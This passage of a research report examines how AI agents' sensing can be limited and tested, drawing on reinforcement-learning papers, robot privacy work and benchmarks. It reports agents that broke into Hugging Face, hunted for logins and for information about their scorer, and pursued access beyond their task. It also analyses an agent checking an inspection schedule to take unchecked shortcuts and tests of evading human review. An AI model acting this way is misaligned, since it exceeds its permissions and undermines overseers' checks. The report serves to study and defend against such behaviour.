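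That result is reassuring about Codex, but it doesn't show that the tendency is limited to hacking. Agents also searched beyond their limits when recreating a piece of software and when publishing a social media post, and neither is a hacking task. The experiments changed the agents' instructions and software but not the model, so somebody who ran the same model with shorter instructions would have less protection.

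Persistence explains more. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working, and agents it let reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. If OpenAI had removed the impossible tasks, or given the agents an acceptable way to stop, the attack might not have happened.

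But persistence alone doesn't explain why the agents looked for information about the scorer, since a persistent agent could have kept attacking the same piece of software. The value of that information may explain it. An agent can pass a solvable task by doing what the test asks, so it gains little from knowing how the scorer works. When the task is impossible, honest work always fails, and whether anything else would pass depends on the scorer, so the agents had a much stronger reason to investigate it.

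Persistence and instrumental information gathering are compatible explanations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes goals at several levels: to succeed at the present task, to do the kinds of things that led to success before, and to gain capabilities that make success more likely in general. This fits OpenAI's own report that some agents stopped considering what would help with their own task and began pursuing access, information and login details that might be useful to the whole group.

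The behaviour of one of the main organisers also suggests that the information was a means to an end. This agent hoped that Hugging Face's servers were connected to the software it had to attack, and assigned other agents to find out. When they found no connection, the organiser seemed to lose interest, although an agent that was simply curious would have had plenty left to explore. METR cautions that the organiser's run ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

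The 700 agents are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because their decisions were not independent. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, they read the same messages, and a quarter of those METR classified were following an assignment from another agent. OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate, which probably made it more willing to follow other agents. The agents that acted before there was an attack to join are better evidence. One of them saw a restricted dataset, guessed that it might help, and asked for a login when nobody had told it to look at Hugging Face.

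## How can an agent's sensing be limited?

Designers can penalize an agent for looking, limit how much it may learn, keep information out of its reach, or remove its reason to look. A penalty is an easy way to stop idle looking, but it does little against an agent that has a strong use for the information. Restrictions that the agent can't change work better against such an agent, provided its designers know what to protect. Any of these methods can make an agent more dangerous. For example, a robot that looks less may not notice a person in its path.

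### Charging for each look

A *measurement cost* is a price subtracted from the reward each time the agent senses. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, trained agents to maximise what they call the *costed return*:

costed return = Σ γᵗ × (reward at step t − price of looking at step t)

Here γ is the discount factor. At every step, the agent chooses a movement and whether to look at the result. If it doesn't look, it estimates its position from what it has learned about the effects of its movements. A penalty for looking changes which policy is best, unlike the potential-based bonuses described earlier, which cancel out over time.

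In a corridor of 11 positions with no randomness, the agent stopped looking altogether in fewer than 30 rounds of training. In two small games, the researchers also compared it with an ordinary agent that looks at every step. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid of ice with holes, and in Taxi it picks up and delivers passengers.

| Game | Steps, ordinary agent | Steps, priced agent | Looks, priced agent |
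|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 13.99 | 18.52 | 10.50 |
| Taxi | 14.83 | 15.30 | 12.13 |

With a penalty for each observation, the agent in Taxi skipped 18% of its observations and its journeys were only 3% longer. In Frozen Lake, it skipped 25%, but its journeys were 32% longer.

*Act-Then-Measure* (Krale, Simão and Jansen, 2023) identifies a serious fault in this method. After each step, the method updates its estimates for "move and look" and "move without looking" with the same reward and the same next position, then subtracts the penalty for looking from the first. Looking therefore always ends up with the lower estimate, however useful the information is, and the trained agent never looks. This does no harm in a predictable world, but it is a bad policy where chance can put the agent somewhere unexpected.

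Their own method compares the price with the value of the information at each step:

1. The agent picks a movement as if it were about to find out exactly where it is.
2. It predicts the probability of each place it could end up.
3. It works out the average reward it could get next if it knew the place, and the average reward of the best single action if it didn't.
4. It looks if the difference, after discounting, is at least the price.

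For example, suppose the best action without looking succeeds 80% of the time, and an agent that looks always succeeds. Looking raises the expected reward from 0.8 to 1, so the agent looks if the penalty for looking is 0.2 or less.

Krale and colleagues tested this on a version of Frozen Lake in which each move had a 50% chance of carrying the agent two squares instead of one. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and each look deducted 0.05. Their agent looked 2.65 times per game on average and had an average return of 0.75 after those deductions. The older agent, which never looked, averaged 0.41.

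The method provably never loses more than the total penalty for looking at every step. This guarantee is weak because, with a penalty of 0.05 per look and a discount factor of 0.95, the loss over a very long run could reach 1, as much as the whole reward for reaching the goal. The worst case arises because the agent chooses its movements as if the next look carried no penalty. It may therefore prefer a route that needs constant looking to an almost equally good route that needs none, even though the method is meant to reduce sensing.

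Real agents also stop looking when it would still be worthwhile. In another test, an agent could look to see whether a gamble had succeeded and, if not, go back and try again. Looking was worthwhile as long as the penalty for it was no more than 0.16. With a penalty of 0.10, an agent that looked could expect a return of 0.875. The better version of the new method got 0.86, while a slower planning method from earlier research never looked and got 0.81. Every method tested stopped looking before the penalty reached 0.16, possibly because of small errors in its estimates.

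### Agents that look less

In *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023) gave agents extra reward for each step they took without looking. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, a step earned 1 with a look and 1.1 without. Their new agent chose an action and how many times to repeat it before looking again. It looked on about 44% of steps in the balancing game and 39% in a game of landing a spacecraft, compared with 73% and 75% for an earlier agent that decided at every step whether to look.

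The earlier agent did look less in Acrobot, a game of swinging a jointed arm above a target height. But once it expected to succeed, it often played the rest of the game without looking, which the paper compares to playing "with its eyes closed". As a result, it sometimes took much longer or failed, both in Acrobot and in the table-tennis game Pong. A robot with the same habit would be most likely to miss a person stepping in front of it when it was confident that it had nearly finished.

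In some applications, taking a measurement does harm that appears only later, so nobody can subtract that harm at the time. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies HeartSteps, a phone programme that encourages people to walk more. Each day, an algorithm decides whether to send a survey asking how committed the user feels to being active, and then whether to suggest a walk. The answer helps it make the second decision, but users who get too many surveys lose interest. The algorithm had no preset penalty for sending a survey, so it had to learn the harm from what happened to users afterwards.

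A survey's value consists of an immediate benefit, which is never negative, and a delayed effect, which can be. This fits Good's theorem, since a survey is no longer free if asking changes the user. In tests on 42 simulated users, each based on data from a real participant, always asking did best when surveys did no harm. When surveys did some harm but the answer could change which message was best, the algorithm that chose when to ask did best. In several other settings where surveys did harm, never asking did best, partly because it doesn't require time to learn about the harm.

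Gao's algorithm learns to ask less only because annoyed users become less active, which lowers its reward. An agent can't learn to protect privacy this way if violating it doesn't lower the reward. A robot that reads the document in the study does just as well at fetching cups afterwards, and the document's owner may never find out.

### What a flat price removes first

A penalty on each observation deters the observations worth least to the agent, which may not be the ones its overseers object to. Consider the software agent from earlier in this report, which could work honestly or take a shortcut that benefited it only if nobody checked. Finding out whether anybody would check was worth 2 to it. Suppose it also sometimes opens unrelated files out of habit, and can reread its instructions to catch a small mistake, which is worth 0.5. If its designers subtract 1 from its reward for every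 file it opens, and each of these actions takes one file, the penalty deters opening unrelated files and rereading the instructions, but not finding out whether anybody will check.

| Look | Worth to the agent | At a price of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated file, opened out of habit | 0 | Stops |
| Its own instructions, read again | 0.5 | Stops |
| The inspection schedule | 2 | Continues |

The penalty for looking makes the agent more careless about its job, and the agent still reads the inspection schedule. Only a penalty above 2 would stop it from reading the schedule, and that would also stop every useful look worth less than the penalty.

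A very small penalty makes more sense. A penalty of 0.01 stops the habit without affecting the other two looks. Reinforcement learning doesn't discourage a robot from pointing its camera at the study when every direction leads to the same reward (see the earlier chapter on training). Any penalty for turning the camera that way makes it a worse choice than the other directions. A small penalty therefore works well against sensing that serves no purpose, but poorly against instrumental information gathering.

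Designers could penalize some looks more than others, such as a penalty of 10 for the study and none for the kitchen. This works if they know in advance which looks to discourage. They also have to choose the right thing to penalize. In these experiments, looking is a separate choice that the agent can switch on or off, but most real actions reveal something as a side effect. An office agent makes one database request whether it asks for two fields in a patient's record or all of them, so designers would have to penalize each field rather than each request.

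### Capping what the agent may learn

Designers can also put a limit on the knowledge itself. A *protected variable* is a fact that they don't want the agent to learn, such as which document is on the desk. *Mutual information* measures how much the agent's observations O tell it about a protected variable S, on average:

I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O)

This is the expected information gain about S, which is the entropy of S before the agent looks minus its average entropy afterwards. Reading the title of the document in the study gives 3 bits. If half of the eight possible documents have blue covers, seeing the colour gives 1 bit. A cap of 1 bit would let the robot see the colour but not read the title.

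This measure has the advantage of counting indirect clues. A list of forbidden files doesn't cover an email that mentions the contents of one, but the email still counts towards the cap because it reduces the agent's uncertainty.

The cap has to apply to everything the agent has observed, because views that are harmless separately can add up. Suppose that a patient in a medical trial is equally likely to have pack A or pack B. A sheet in another room shows which pack contains the drug, and this was decided by a fair coin. The protected variable is whether the patient is taking the drug. The pack alone gives no information about this, and neither does the sheet. An agent that sees both knows the answer:

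I(S; pack, sheet) = I(S; pack) + I(S; sheet | pack) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit

A rule that approved each look separately would allow both. Weak clues can also add up. A glance that gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time provides only about 0.03 bits of information. But if the errors are independent, an agent that takes 101 such glances and takes the majority answer will be right about 98% of the time.

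Mutual information is also only an average. If a view completely reveals a 1-bit secret one time in ten and otherwise reveals nothing, it gives 0.1 bits, even though one person in ten has the whole secret exposed. To calculate the cap, designers also need to name the protected variable and know how every observation relates to it, and nobody has a model that good for a robot in a furnished house.

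### The panda and the two-bit sensor

A worst-case limit avoids the problem with averages. The roboticist Jason O'Kane proposed one in 2008, using the example of a robot that follows a giant panda through a nature reserve. The reserve's staff want to know roughly where the panda is, but poachers may be able to read everything the robot records. O'Kane gave the robot a two-bit sensor that reports only whether the panda is to the front left, front right, back left or back right. The region where the panda could be must always fit inside a large circle, so that the staff can follow it, and contain a small circle, so that the poachers can't find it.

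Zhang and Shell (2018), in *Complete characterization of a class of privacy-preserving tracking problems*, worked out when a robot can track a panda moving along a line while preserving the panda's privacy. The robot knows only a range of possible positions, which grows whenever the panda moves and shrinks whenever the robot looks.

Suppose that the panda can move 3 metres either way between looks, so the range grows by 6 metres each time. The staff need a range of at most 10 metres, and the panda is safe only if the range is at least 8. The robot starts with a range of 10:

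- The panda moves, and the range grows to 16. The robot asks whether the panda is left or right of the middle, and the range falls to 8, which is allowed.
- The panda moves again, and the range grows to 14. Without looking, the robot has lost track of the panda. If it looks, at least one of the two possible answers narrows the range to 7 metres or less, and the poachers could find the panda.

The robot asked the same kind of question both times, but only the first look was safe. If the panda needed only 4 metres of uncertainty, the robot could keep halving the range forever, and the range would settle at about 6 metres.

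A better sensor doesn't solve the harder case, because detecting which third of the range the panda was in would narrow its position to less than 5 metres. Zhang and Shell prove that some of these problems have no solution however finely the robot can sense, and that in some borderline cases whether a solution exists depends on how much the robot knew at the start. Designers therefore can't assume there is always a safe amount of sensing between too little and too much.

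### Plans that hide what the robot knows

Sometimes a robot can't do its job without learning confidential information. *Finding plans subject to stipulations on what information they divulge* (Zhang, Shell and O'Kane, 2018) gives the example of a robot that inspects a nuclear site. The robot has to measure radioactivity, but the right place to measure depends on which of two types of reactor the site has. The reactor type is confidential, yet a rule that the robot must never learn it would make the inspection impossible.

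They therefore limit what an outside observer can work out. A *stipulation* is a logical condition on the observer's knowledge, such as "the observer learns whether radioactivity is high, but never learns the type of reactor". The planner tracks every situation that would look the same to the observer, and rejects any plan that could let the observer learn more than the stipulation allows. It can also design a *disclosure policy*, which makes certain actions or readings look identical to the observer.

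The inspection site was a three-by-four grid. The planner found a plan in 11 seconds when the researchers supplied the disclosure policy, but it didn't finish in a reasonable time when it had to find both the plan and the policy. It did find both on a smaller problem, where the robot travelled at least one unnecessary loop before going to a charging station so that the observer couldn't tell which of two stations it had reached. The researchers write that their results have "grim implications for computational requirements".

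This approach protects secrets from eavesdroppers, but the robot still knows the type of reactor. It doesn't stop an agent from using what it has learned, and could make such an agent harder to supervise, because the robot deliberately makes different actions look alike. Designers would therefore need to give overseers a separate, complete record and keep it from the observers they were worried about.

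### Sensors, filters and permissions

Penalizing observations or restricting how an agent plans limits its sensing only if its policy works as intended. Designers can also limit sensing from outside the policy, by controlling which sensors the agent has. A robot without a microphone can't overhear anything, whatever policy it has learned.

Fewer or coarser sensors are the most reliable limit of this kind, but they can be hard to choose because sensors that serve a task equally well may reveal different things. Suppose one sensor can report only that somebody is upstairs, while another sometimes adds that they are in the bathroom. A plan that has to work every time can't depend on the extra detail, so the two sensors are equally good for guaranteeing that the robot does its job, but the second is more intrusive. Zhang and Shell (2021), in *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information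 is preferred*, show that a useful way of grouping sensors treats such a pair as equivalent because it assumes that extra detail does no harm. Designers need to distinguish between such sensors when there is something the robot must not learn.

A filter on the device can blur faces or discard speech before the rest of the system receives the data. Designers can then keep an ordinary camera, but the filter protects only against someone who can't reach the unfiltered data. In the panda example, Zhang and Shell rule out blurring or deleting the data afterwards, because poachers who had broken into the robot might already have copied the originals. An agent that can change its own software poses a similar problem. The agent in the previous section that discovered its browser had administrator powers could have turned off a filter running in that browser.

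Access permissions limit what a software agent can observe, much as a coarser sensor would. An agent whose login covers only two fields of a patient's record, neither of them the home address, can't get the address by requesting the whole record. The server has to enforce the limit, because an agent that is merely told to read only the calendar can still open the inbox. The agent must also be unable to get other logins. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found working ones on the internet. Permissions don't change the agent's reason to look for information, so an agent blocked from one source may try another.

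Deleting an agent's memory after each job limits what it can do with something it saw by chance. A robot that forgets the document overnight can't use the contents a month later. Deletion doesn't help if the agent uses the information straight away or leaves itself a record, as the forgetful agent did when it used its first choice to remember a coin. A software agent could leave one in a file name or a message to another agent. Deletion also destroys evidence, so overseers may want to keep a log that the agent can't read.

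### Keeping the robot away

A robot can't film a room it never passes. PANav, a system from Yu and colleagues, uses a vision-language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to pick the most private route through an office from those that stay in the corridors. It queries the model five times and takes the most common answer. The researchers also used the method to guide a real robot around a small office.

This is useful evidence that a planner can take privacy into account without a formula written for each building. But the test compared the planner only with the shortest route, so a simple rule such as "avoid the corridor with the most offices" might have done as well. The test also covered only three journeys in each of three buildings.

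The privacy risk score depends on how far each point of the route is from offices, conference rooms and other obstacles on the map. It doesn't count people or what the robot's camera records. As published, the formula gives the highest risk to the points *farthest* from those obstacles, so it may measure how open a space is more than how close the robot comes to people at their desks. The route also doesn't prevent the robot from turning its camera towards an open door as it travels.

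### Removing the reason to look

An agent has no reason to learn a fact that can't change its best decision. Designers can therefore try to remove an agent's incentive to observe a protected variable (its "observation incentive", in the terminology of causal influence diagrams) by making the reward independent of that variable.

In the inspection example, where overseers check half of the jobs and an unnoticed shortcut earns 10, raising the pay for honest work lowers the value of finding out about checks:

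| Pay for honest work | Value of finding out |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 |

If the reward for honest work is 10, the agent can't gain by taking the shortcut even when it is sure that nobody will check. Designers could get the same result by checking every job. Either method makes the inspection schedule useless to the agent without making its instructions harder to reread, which a flat penalty failed to do. Designers can also combine a higher reward with a penalty for opening the schedule. If they can offer only 8 for honest work, a penalty just above 1 is enough, where before it had to be above 2.

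When the value of reading the schedule reaches zero, the agent is indifferent to reading it and might still do so out of habit. A very small penalty for reading prevents that too.

The method fails when the agent is wrong about what its reward depends on. OpenAI's hacking test never checked how agents had obtained the right answers, so their reward was already independent of any such check. But the agents believed there was a check and spent days looking for information about it. For the method to work, the agent has to know that the fact doesn't affect its reward, and its earlier training must not have taught it that looking for such facts is usually rewarded.

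A protected fact may also be useful to the agent for reasons unrelated to the reward its designers specified. A knowledge-seeking agent, for example, would read the schedule whatever that reward was. Many protected facts also can't be made irrelevant, because the task depends on them. A robot that helps someone take their medicine has to know which medicine they take.

### Why robots need to look for people

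All of these limits can remove sensing that protects people. As Li and colleagues point out in their review of active visual perception, a driverless car can't directly assess a road user hidden from its sensors, and better software for interpreting images can't fully make up for evidence the car never collected. To get that evidence, the car has to move or look again.

A penalty for sensing can easily discourage safety checks. Suppose a robot is about to reverse and there is a one in a thousand chance that somebody is standing behind it. Its designers subtract 50 from its reward if it hits a person, so a look that would prevent this is worth at most 0.05. If each look subtracts 0.1, the robot reverses without looking. It would look if hitting a person subtracted 1,000, because the look could then be worth as much as 1. If the designers left collisions out of the reward, any penalty for looking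 would stop the safety check as well as the unnecessary looks that the penalty was meant to prevent.

An agent can correctly calculate the value of an observation and still hurt somebody, because that value depends on the penalty people chose for causing harm. Requiring certain observations is safer than letting the agent decide whether to make them. For example, a robot could have a separate system that always checks for people and can stop the motors, but doesn't pass its images to the task planner.

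### Why agents should ask

Agents also become safer by seeking information about what people want. The *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a simple model of this. In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know whether a person would approve. It can act, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans and let them decide.

Suppose that the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and that the robot wants whatever is best for the person:

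- If it acts at once, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it asks, the person allows only the good action, so it can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Asking is worth 4 more than acting, for the same reason that looking helps in Good's theorem. The robot has an incentive to leave the person in charge of the off switch because the person's decision gives it information. This incentive disappears if the robot is already certain what the person wants, or if the person often decides badly. With these numbers, asking is no better than acting if the person makes the wrong decision 40% of the time.

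A flat penalty can also remove this incentive. If the designers imposed a penalty of 5 on every request for information, including questions to people, asking would be worth 6 − 5 = 1, and the robot would do better to act without permission.

In 2016, David Krueger and colleagues studied agents that find out how well they did only if they accept a penalty for the feedback. Gao and colleagues explain that such an agent eventually stops requesting feedback because it learns what reward to expect. An agent that accepts a penalty to see the state of the world may need to keep observing, because the world keeps changing in ways it can't predict.

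What people want often changes, as the state of the world does. If an agent treats its overseers' wishes as a fixed reward that it has already learned, it will stop asking about them and may miss a change of mind. Designers should model those wishes as changeable, so that asking remains useful to the agent.

A related gap is that much of the research on pricing assumes an agent still receives the reward for steps it didn't observe. Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn argue that the agent couldn't know this reward without looking. In real use, an agent that saves money by looking less may also get less feedback about its mistakes.

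### When to limit and when to look

More sensing is better when people want the agent to act on what it learns. A robot should check whether somebody is behind it, and a software agent should check whether its user meant to delete a folder. Designers should let the agent make these checks without penalty or require it to make them, and the reward should account for the harm they prevent.

Limits on sensing are justified when people don't want the agent to act on a fact at all, such as the title of the document in the study or the time of the next inspection. If the agent has no use for the fact, a small penalty on sensing is enough. If the fact is useful to the agent, designers should remove that advantage where they can and enforce permissions that the agent can't change. They shouldn't rely on a large penalty, because it would discourage safety checks and questions before it prevented the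 unwanted sensing.

Sensing is hardest to limit when the same observation gives an agent both information it needs and information that should stay private. A camera that shows a robot where people are also shows who they are and what they are doing. A coarser sensor can often separate the two, since a robot can avoid a person without recognising their face. Sometimes no sensor can, as with the panda whose location had to stay uncertain by at least 8 metres while its keepers would accept at most 10. The problem becomes solvable if the keepers can accept 16 metres. A household robot could make a similar trade by moving more slowly when people are nearby, because it would have more time to stop and wouldn't need to know their positions so precisely.

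## How can one test whether an agent senses more than it needs?

The most direct way is to run an agent through episodes that differ only in how useful one fact is to the agent, and check whether it looks for that fact more often when the fact is useful. No published study seems to have done this. Existing tests measure related things, such as whether a model recognises a private object, chooses a considerate action or can find hidden files, but an agent could do well on all of them and still look for information it doesn't need.

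### Recognising what is private

In *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a three-tier test called ImmersedPrivacy for the kind of vision-language model that might control a home robot. They gave 12 models pictures, video and sound from a simulator, in more than 400 scenarios set in homes, offices, restaurants and public places.

In the first tier, the model sees up to 20 objects on a desk or shelf and lists the sensitive ones, such as a social security card or a medical record. In the second, it has a job such as cleaning an office and must pick the most appropriate action, which depends on whether the room is empty or people are holding a meeting. People rated the actions to determine which was best, and no model picked it more than 65% of the time. When the job was to bring somebody water, nine out of ten models chose to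 talk to the person even if they were on the phone. Some models made the opposite mistake and knocked at an empty office.

The third tier gives the model a task that conflicts with someone's privacy. The model watches a person hide an object and hears them say that they want to keep it private. Someone who doesn't know this then asks for everything on the desk to be moved elsewhere. The model sees three possible actions and should select only the two that don't involve handling the hidden object. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 51% of cases, compared with 14% for random guessing.

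In the second and third tiers, the simulator supplies all the images and sounds, so the model has no sensing to choose. One version of the first tier gives it a limited choice:

1. The model sees three pictures taken from about 60 centimetres away, where small text is usually unreadable.
2. It either gives its answer or asks for closer pictures, taken from about 50 centimetres.
3. If it asks again, it gets pictures from about 30 centimetres, where it can generally read text, and then it has to answer.

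With closer views available, most models found about 80% of the sensitive objects regardless of clutter, but several flagged more harmless objects as clutter grew. Some models requested many more views than others, and requesting more didn't reliably lead to better judgement. In a separate check, Wang and colleagues showed models the close-ups, asked them to list every object, and then asked which were sensitive. Qwen3-Omni-Flash listed the sensitive object about 85% of the time, but in 28% to 38% of all cases it listed the object and then failed to flag it.

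Wang and colleagues recorded how many rounds each model used, but this count doesn't measure unneeded sensing. They told the models that a wrong or incomplete answer counted as a failure, while asking for a closer view was always safe and never penalised. A model that followed these instructions would ask for more views whenever it had any doubt. The final pictures are also centred on the sensitive object, so a model that asks for another look is shown the medical record even if it wasn't looking for it. The test gives a robot no credit for recognising a medical record from across the room and staying away from it, as a considerate robot would.

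EAPrivacy, an earlier benchmark from the same research group, describes its scenes in text. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) tested 16 models on its four tiers. In one tier, where the social setting changed, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the most appropriate action 59% of the time. Another tier asked models to plan a job, such as clearing a desk, that conflicted with somebody's wish to keep an object private. A plan counted as a violation if it touched or revealed the object. Models put the task first in up to 86% of cases, according to the paper's summary, though its results table includes one model at 98%. Even the best models did so in 71% of cases.

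GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, violated privacy in 78% of the plans it wrote itself, but when Shen and colleagues offered it three ready-made actions, it picked a harmless one every time. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss what a model does when it has to come up with the options itself. So a test of sensing should let the agent decide where to look, rather than have it judge which observations would be acceptable.

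EAPrivacy can't test whether an agent senses more than it needs, because its text lists every object in the scene and leaves nothing to look for. But its last tier presents the model with something like a cry for help from a neighbouring flat, where respecting the neighbours' privacy is the wrong decision. A test of unneeded sensing needs some cases like this, because otherwise a robot that never looked at anything would get a perfect score.

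### Finding things out on request

Other tests let agents look wherever they like, but reward them for finding as much as possible. In *MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024), language-model agents explored a Linux computer that contained hidden files, logs and unfamiliar commands. In the *directed* version, the agent received its questions first, such as what happens on the system every five minutes and what the value of a secret "backdoor key" is. In the *undirected* version, it had to learn all it could about the computer before receiving questions. Fronsdal and Lindner included these tasks partly because seeking knowledge can be a component of seeking power.

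Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the directed version ten times without hints. It found the key in six attempts, found a limit on file sizes in nine, and noticed in seven that it was running inside a container, an isolated environment for software. With the strongest hints, it found the key every time but mentioned the container only once.

The undirected version doesn't test curiosity, because its instructions tell the agent to gather as much information as possible. Everything the agent reads is therefore needed for the task, and an agent that read everything because it was told to would get the same score as one that would have done so without the instruction.

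No results for newer models on these two exploration tasks seem to be public. The nearest successors are the 11 Google DeepMind challenges in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues). Three of them draw on other tasks in MISR. In one of the 11, the agent needs information from an earlier job and has to find it in its own log files. In another, it can reach its goal only by changing a setting that determines how often a person reviews its actions. A model passes a challenge if it succeeds in more than 20% of attempts.

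The models from 2025 or earlier that Phuong and colleagues tested passed three of the 11 challenges. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public version of the challenges, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as solving ten of the 11 in an easier form but three in the hard form. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also reports a score of three. Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that the next model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, including the one about human review. The model's results on the other challenges were inconsistent.

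These scores understate what agents can do now. In July 2026, the agents that broke into Hugging Face found working logins and private code, although nobody had asked them to look. The main uncertainty is how often agents will do this, and Phuong and colleagues say that their challenges measure capability, not propensity.

Looking at pictures is a different skill, and models were still bad at it in mid-2026. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the best of six models solved 10.6% of 85 visual puzzles, such as counting faces or tangled loops, while people solved 96.1%. The exam scores only the final answer. A model this bad at looking might take many useless looks out of clumsiness, and a test for unneeded sensing would have to distinguish these from looks taken out of curiosity.

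Two measures from earlier in this report come closer to testing this because they quantify sensing directly. The first is the share of a robot's path with people in view, but it includes views the job required. The second is the rate at which office agents obtain data their task doesn't need. This rate shows how often unneeded sensing occurs but not why, because nobody varied whether the extra data was useful to the agent.

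### Matched episodes

A test that varied this could use the software agent from earlier, which can do a job honestly or take a shortcut. Overseers check half of the jobs. The protected fact is whether they will check this one, and the answer is in a file that the agent can open but doesn't need. The tester prepares three versions of the job:

- **Useful.** Honest work earns 6. The shortcut earns 10 if nobody checks and 0 if somebody does. Reading the file is worth 2 to the agent.
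- **Useless.** Honest work earns 11 and nothing else changes. The file still contains one bit of information, but the agent does best to work honestly whatever it says.
- **Absent.** Honest work earns 11, and the file is a copy of instructions the agent has already read, with a name that makes this clear. The agent has nothing to learn from it.

Each version differs from the next in only one respect. The tester runs each episode with a fresh copy of the agent, which knows nothing about the other versions, and records whether it opens the file. Two subtractions then separate the possible reasons for looking:

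curiosity = opening rate when useless − opening rate when absent

strategic looking = opening rate when useful − opening rate when useless

The numbers in this table are invented, to show what four different agents might look like after 200 episodes of each version:

| Agent | Useful | Useless | Absent | Curiosity | Strategic looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 3% | 3% | 0 points | 0 points |
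| B | 41% | 40% | 40% | 0 points | 1 point |
| C | 62% | 61% | 4% | 57 points | 1 point |
| D | 55% | 6% | 5% | 1 point | 49 points |

Agent A does its job and rarely opens the file. Agent B opens it just as often when it contains nothing new, so it probably has a habit of opening whatever is in the folder. Agent C opens it when it can learn something, whether or not that helps with the job. Agent D opens it when doing so helps with the job. Somebody who ran only the version in which the file is useful would conclude that C was the worst of the four and B and D were fairly similar.

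Designers should respond differently to each case. A very small penalty for opening files should stop B's habit but not D's strategic looking, which they should address by changing the payoffs or locking the file. For C, they could check whether its training included a curiosity bonus.

Checking every job would also make the fact useless, but the file would then contain no information, so C would lose interest too. Checking 90% of jobs lowers the information in the file from 1 bit to 0.47, while changing the pay for honest work leaves it at 1 bit. The tester can also raise the pay in steps, from 6 to 8 and then 10. D should open the file less often at each step, while C should open it as often as before.

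A higher reward might have other effects, such as making an agent work more carefully and read more of everything. To check for this, the tester can add a second unneeded file whose contents are never useful. If the agent opens that file more or less often when the reward changes, the tester should subtract that difference from the change measured for the first file.

An agent might also leave the schedule alone because it can't find it. Existing tests of ability can help check for this. The tester asks other copies of the agent to find out whether anybody will check the job. If 95% of them succeed but the agent rarely opens the schedule in the main test, that suggests restraint. If only 10% succeed, the main test's result is very weak evidence of what a more capable model would do.

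Two hundred episodes are plenty to detect a difference as large as D's, which would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Rare behaviour requires more episodes, about 760 of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%. Running that many is practical for a software agent but not for a physical robot, so tests of robots would mostly have to take place in simulation.

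Asking the agent why it opened the file would be easier but less reliable. In *Why did my model do that?*, a model endorsed many motives at once when it justified its actions. Experiments that changed the scenario showed that the factor it cited most often was not the one with the largest effect on its behaviour. The curiosity test by Amayuelas and colleagues also relies on a comparison, but it requires removing the agent's curiosity signal. Matched episodes change only the agent's surroundings, so an outside auditor could run them.

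### What the agent remembers and how it uses it

Counting how often the agent opens one file misses other ways it could learn the same fact, such as reading an email from a colleague who has seen the schedule. To check whether the fact is in the agent's memory, the tester can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the fact from the agent's internal activity at the end of an episode, and then test it on episodes not used for training.

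Since overseers check half of the jobs at random, a probe that finds nothing will be right 50% of the time. If the agent learns the fact only from the file, and remembers it perfectly, the best possible probe will be right at a rate of

½ + ½ × opening rate

For an agent that opens the file in 3% of episodes, this is 51.5%. If the probe is in fact right 90% of the time, the agent's memory contains at least 0.53 bits about the check, and nearly all of that must have come from somewhere other than the file. The tester would have to search the log for the source.

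The absent version is a control in which the tester tosses a coin to label each episode "check" or "no check" but leaves no trace of the result anywhere. If the probe still does better than chance, something is wrong with the experiment. In the other versions, a probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because the agent may store the fact in a form that a simple classifier can't read, or outside itself in a file name or a message. Outsiders often can't see a commercial model's internal activity. They can question the agent afterwards, as in one of the office benchmarks, but an agent that had reason to hide what it knew could lie.

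An agent may also remember a fact without using it. In the useful version, the tester can compare how often the agent takes the shortcut on jobs that overseers will check and on jobs they won't. An agent can't treat the two kinds of job differently unless it knows which is which, so if D takes the shortcut on 55% of unchecked jobs and no checked ones, it is using what it read. C opened the file out of curiosity, but it might do the same once it knows that nobody will check, because the shortcut is then the better option. Curiosity can therefore lead to the same harm as strategic looking, and the opening rates alone wouldn't show it.

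### The least sensing that would do

Matched episodes show why an agent looks, but not how much it looks beyond what the job requires. For that, the tester needs a baseline, which is the least an agent could learn about the protected fact while doing the job equally well:

excess = bits the agent learned − fewest bits that any equally good way of doing the job reveals

Suppose the household robot has to carry the cup through the study. It has to see the desk to avoid it, and it can't help also seeing the colour of the document's cover, which gives it 1 bit. A robot that also reads the title learns 3 bits in total, so its excess is 2 bits. If an equally good route bypassed the study, its excess would be 3 bits.

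In a small simulated world, a computer can find the baseline, the least sensing the job requires, by searching through all the ways of doing the job. In a larger world, the tester can estimate it by deletion. The tester takes a job that the agent completed, blanks out one observation, and reruns the job several times. If the agent succeeds as often as before, the tester leaves that observation blank and tries the next one.

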